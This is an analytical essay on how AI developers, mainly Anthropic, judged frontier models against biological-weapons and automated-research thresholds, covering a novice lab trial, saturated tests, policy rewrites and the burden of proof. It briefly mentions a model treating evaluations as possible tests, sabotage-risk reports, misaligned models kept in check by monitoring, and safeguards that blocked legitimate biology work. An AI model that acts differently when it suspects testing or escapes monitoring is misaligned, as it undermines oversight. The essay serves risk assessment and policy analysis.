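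Hong and colleagues recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it. The people who judged the samples didn't know who had used a model.

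The main question was how many participants would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Many of the models they used had already beaten experts on written virology tests, so a model's high test scores did not ensure that novices using it could complete the tasks.

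Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

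A developer might want to use this result as evidence that the models of 2025 could not help novices. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% to succeed without a model and 40% with one. At the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose that, before the trial, a doubling and no effect at all were equally likely. If there is no effect, the usual statistical test will find nothing about 95% of the time, so after a negative result the probability of a doubling is still

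0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

This uses only the fact that the difference was not significant and leaves out the trial's other results. On cell culture, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Participants with models were also further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

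The result is a poor guide to later models and more skillful users. GPT-5 became available to participants only on August 7, two weeks before the trial ended. The models made mistakes with DNA sequences, a kind of weakness that developers work to remove, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer of them. They also warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. By the time they published, in February 2026, Anthropic had released a model that did much better on written biology tests than the models in the trial.

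### Opus 4.6 and the saturated tests

That model was Claude Opus 4.6. It already had ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached the next two thresholds. These were the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program and the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Many of the rule-out tests for these thresholds had become saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out any longer. In 2025, Opus 4 scored clearly below the mark on four of six short tasks in computational biology. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the mark on all six. It also beat human experts on another set of computational biology problems and solved nearly all the public Cybench hacking exercises when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic had no formal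 threshold for hacking, but it said it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress there.

The argument about weapons therefore relied on slower studies with people. In one, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that fewer than 4.5 would be an important signal of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8 because it thought the new figure better represented the difficulty of carrying out a written protocol. The change did not affect this decision, since Opus 4.6 averaged more failures than either threshold. But it more than doubled the model's margin, from 2.1 failures to 4.8.

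The averages are also hard to compare across models because participants had different amounts of time. They made an average of 8.4 critical failures with Opus 4 in two days, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 in three days and 5.6 with Opus 4.5 in four days. The extra time alone could explain the lower averages, so the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not mean that progress had stopped.

In another study, 20 biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours designing new biological procedures. Those who used a model scored about twice as high as those who didn't, but the graders judged no plan both highly creative and likely to work. More than a dozen specialists who questioned the model found it useful for reading and brainstorming, but overconfident and poor at telling good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the weapons threshold, but said this conclusion was less clear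 than it would like.

For automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff about whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

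Asking people to explain surprising answers is reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven who said no. Some of them might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds. Following up only the yes answers can lower their number but never raise it. The staff were also judging their employer's product, though they know the job in question better than any outsider.

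One test result weakened the case for ruling this threshold out. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 made a piece of software run 427 times as fast, exceeding Anthropic's mark of 300 times, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. The standard scaffold had achieved less than half the 427-fold speedup. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that the tools, rather than the model, might be limiting performance. It called the case for ruling the threshold out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described the situation as a "gray zone".

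Anthropic then met part of the requirements for a model over the threshold by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. It did this so that its compliance would not depend entirely on a subjective judgment. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but wrote that the process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

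### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Later in February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the announcement, Anthropic said it had expected that when a model reached a threshold, the company would add safeguards and the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. In its view, the thresholds did lead it to add safeguards, but the evidence mostly failed to persuade others because fixed capability levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to thresholds, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

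Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

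This concedes much of what Stein-Perlman had said about biology tests. It also shows a timing problem with the evidence. Quick tests are available before a release, but they saturate. Human studies are better evidence of how much a model really helps people, but by the time the results arrive, the company has already replaced the model that was studied. Anthropic can still learn from a slow study of an old model, but only if it knows how far to adjust the result upward for everything that has changed since.

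Anthropic gave two other reasons. The first was that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety regulation. The second was that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report from the research organization RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Even perfect capability tests would not have solved either problem, though a developer that had them could have made a better case to governments.

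GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This incentive is a reason for some suspicion about its earlier judgments in ambiguous cases, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

Anthropic's new policy keeps the thresholds but no longer ties each one to a fixed list of safeguards for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold "make a strong argument" that the harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic itself commits to a separate, less demanding set of measures, because it was unwilling to follow the full recommendations if its competitors did not.

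### Two weapons thresholds in 2026

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

In 2026, Anthropic largely stopped trying to rule out the lower threshold for its strongest models. In April, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's system card. Anthropic applied the safeguards for a model that could take a novice all the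 way to a weapon, which doesn't mean anyone had shown that Opus 5.5 could do so.

The higher threshold was harder to judge, and Anthropic changed its wording while judging models against it, calling the change a clarification. Version 3.0 of the RSP described a model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In May 2026, version 3.3 replaced this with a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

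The difference mattered two weeks later, when Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same system card, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes close to the old threshold but may not fully meet it, since the old threshold also required the potential for damage far worse than a pandemic like COVID-19. A reader who compared only the verdicts on successive models would miss that the threshold had changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated research among the changes since the previous report.

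Anthropic also ruled out capabilities in some models by comparing them with other models. In June, it concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automated research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, this conclusion is only as reliable as the earlier judgment of the model used for comparison.

By September, the argument for ruling out novel-weapons capability depended mostly on what experts thought of a model's advice. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the case for Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on the model's failure to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people questioned it. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for the novel-weapons threshold in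 May.

Experts can notice things that a fixed test would miss. A virologist can report an unfamiliar but workable method that the model proposes, even if no one had thought to test for it. But nobody has measured how often a panel of experts would fail to recognize a dangerous model. It is also hard to judge whether an idea is both new and workable when nobody can safely try it.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The model often treated its situation as a possible test, which makes its failures somewhat harder to interpret. Anthropic did not rely on inability alone when it released the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the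 same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access.

Its argument about misaligned models, which might pursue harmful goals of their own, has changed in the same way. The August *Risk Report* makes eight main claims in its case about high-stakes settings. Only the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is about inability. The others are mainly about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether monitoring and other measures would prevent a catastrophe.

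### Who has to prove what?

These decisions reversed the burden of proof, at least for the lower weapons threshold. When developers relied on low scores, they released a model with ordinary safeguards unless tests showed that it was dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and also if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Under this rule, inconclusive tests lead to stronger safeguards.

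A simple comparison of costs shows why this can be right even if the model is probably harmless. Let *p* be the probability that the model is capable, *H* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

pH > c, or p > c/H.

If the harm is 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should add them whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 1%. In the earlier example, with a prior of 20% and a test with a sensitivity of 0.8, that probability was still 4.8% after the model failed the test, so the developer should add the safeguards. Ruling out the capability would take much better evidence than showing that the model probably lacks it.

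Safeguards have drawbacks, and much of the burden falls on people with harmless purposes. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers, it expected some false positives and a moderate increase in computing costs. The safeguards became more noticeable with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had set them conservatively to release the model quickly. They sometimes caught harmless questions, and on average they passed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions.

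An average over all users is a poor guide to how often biologists were blocked, because they were much more likely to ask the kind of question that triggered the safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. If it was right that it could safely remove so many blocks, most of them had been stopping legitimate work.

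Adding safeguards as a precaution also leaves open whether the model needed them, because the developer then has less reason to pay for a long study to find out. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. It had protected its own products, but it told governments and competitors only that it could not rule the danger out, and it considered this a weak case for asking them to act.

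The reversed burden is hardest to maintain where the required safeguards are most demanding. For known weapons, adding classifiers was practical enough that Anthropic could do it and stop arguing about the threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. For automated research, it extends that standard to attackers backed by leading states. A developer that had to meet such standards whenever its tests were inconclusive might have to stop releasing models. In 2026, Anthropic continued to argue inability for these two thresholds, using tests that it had already described as increasingly unable to settle the question.
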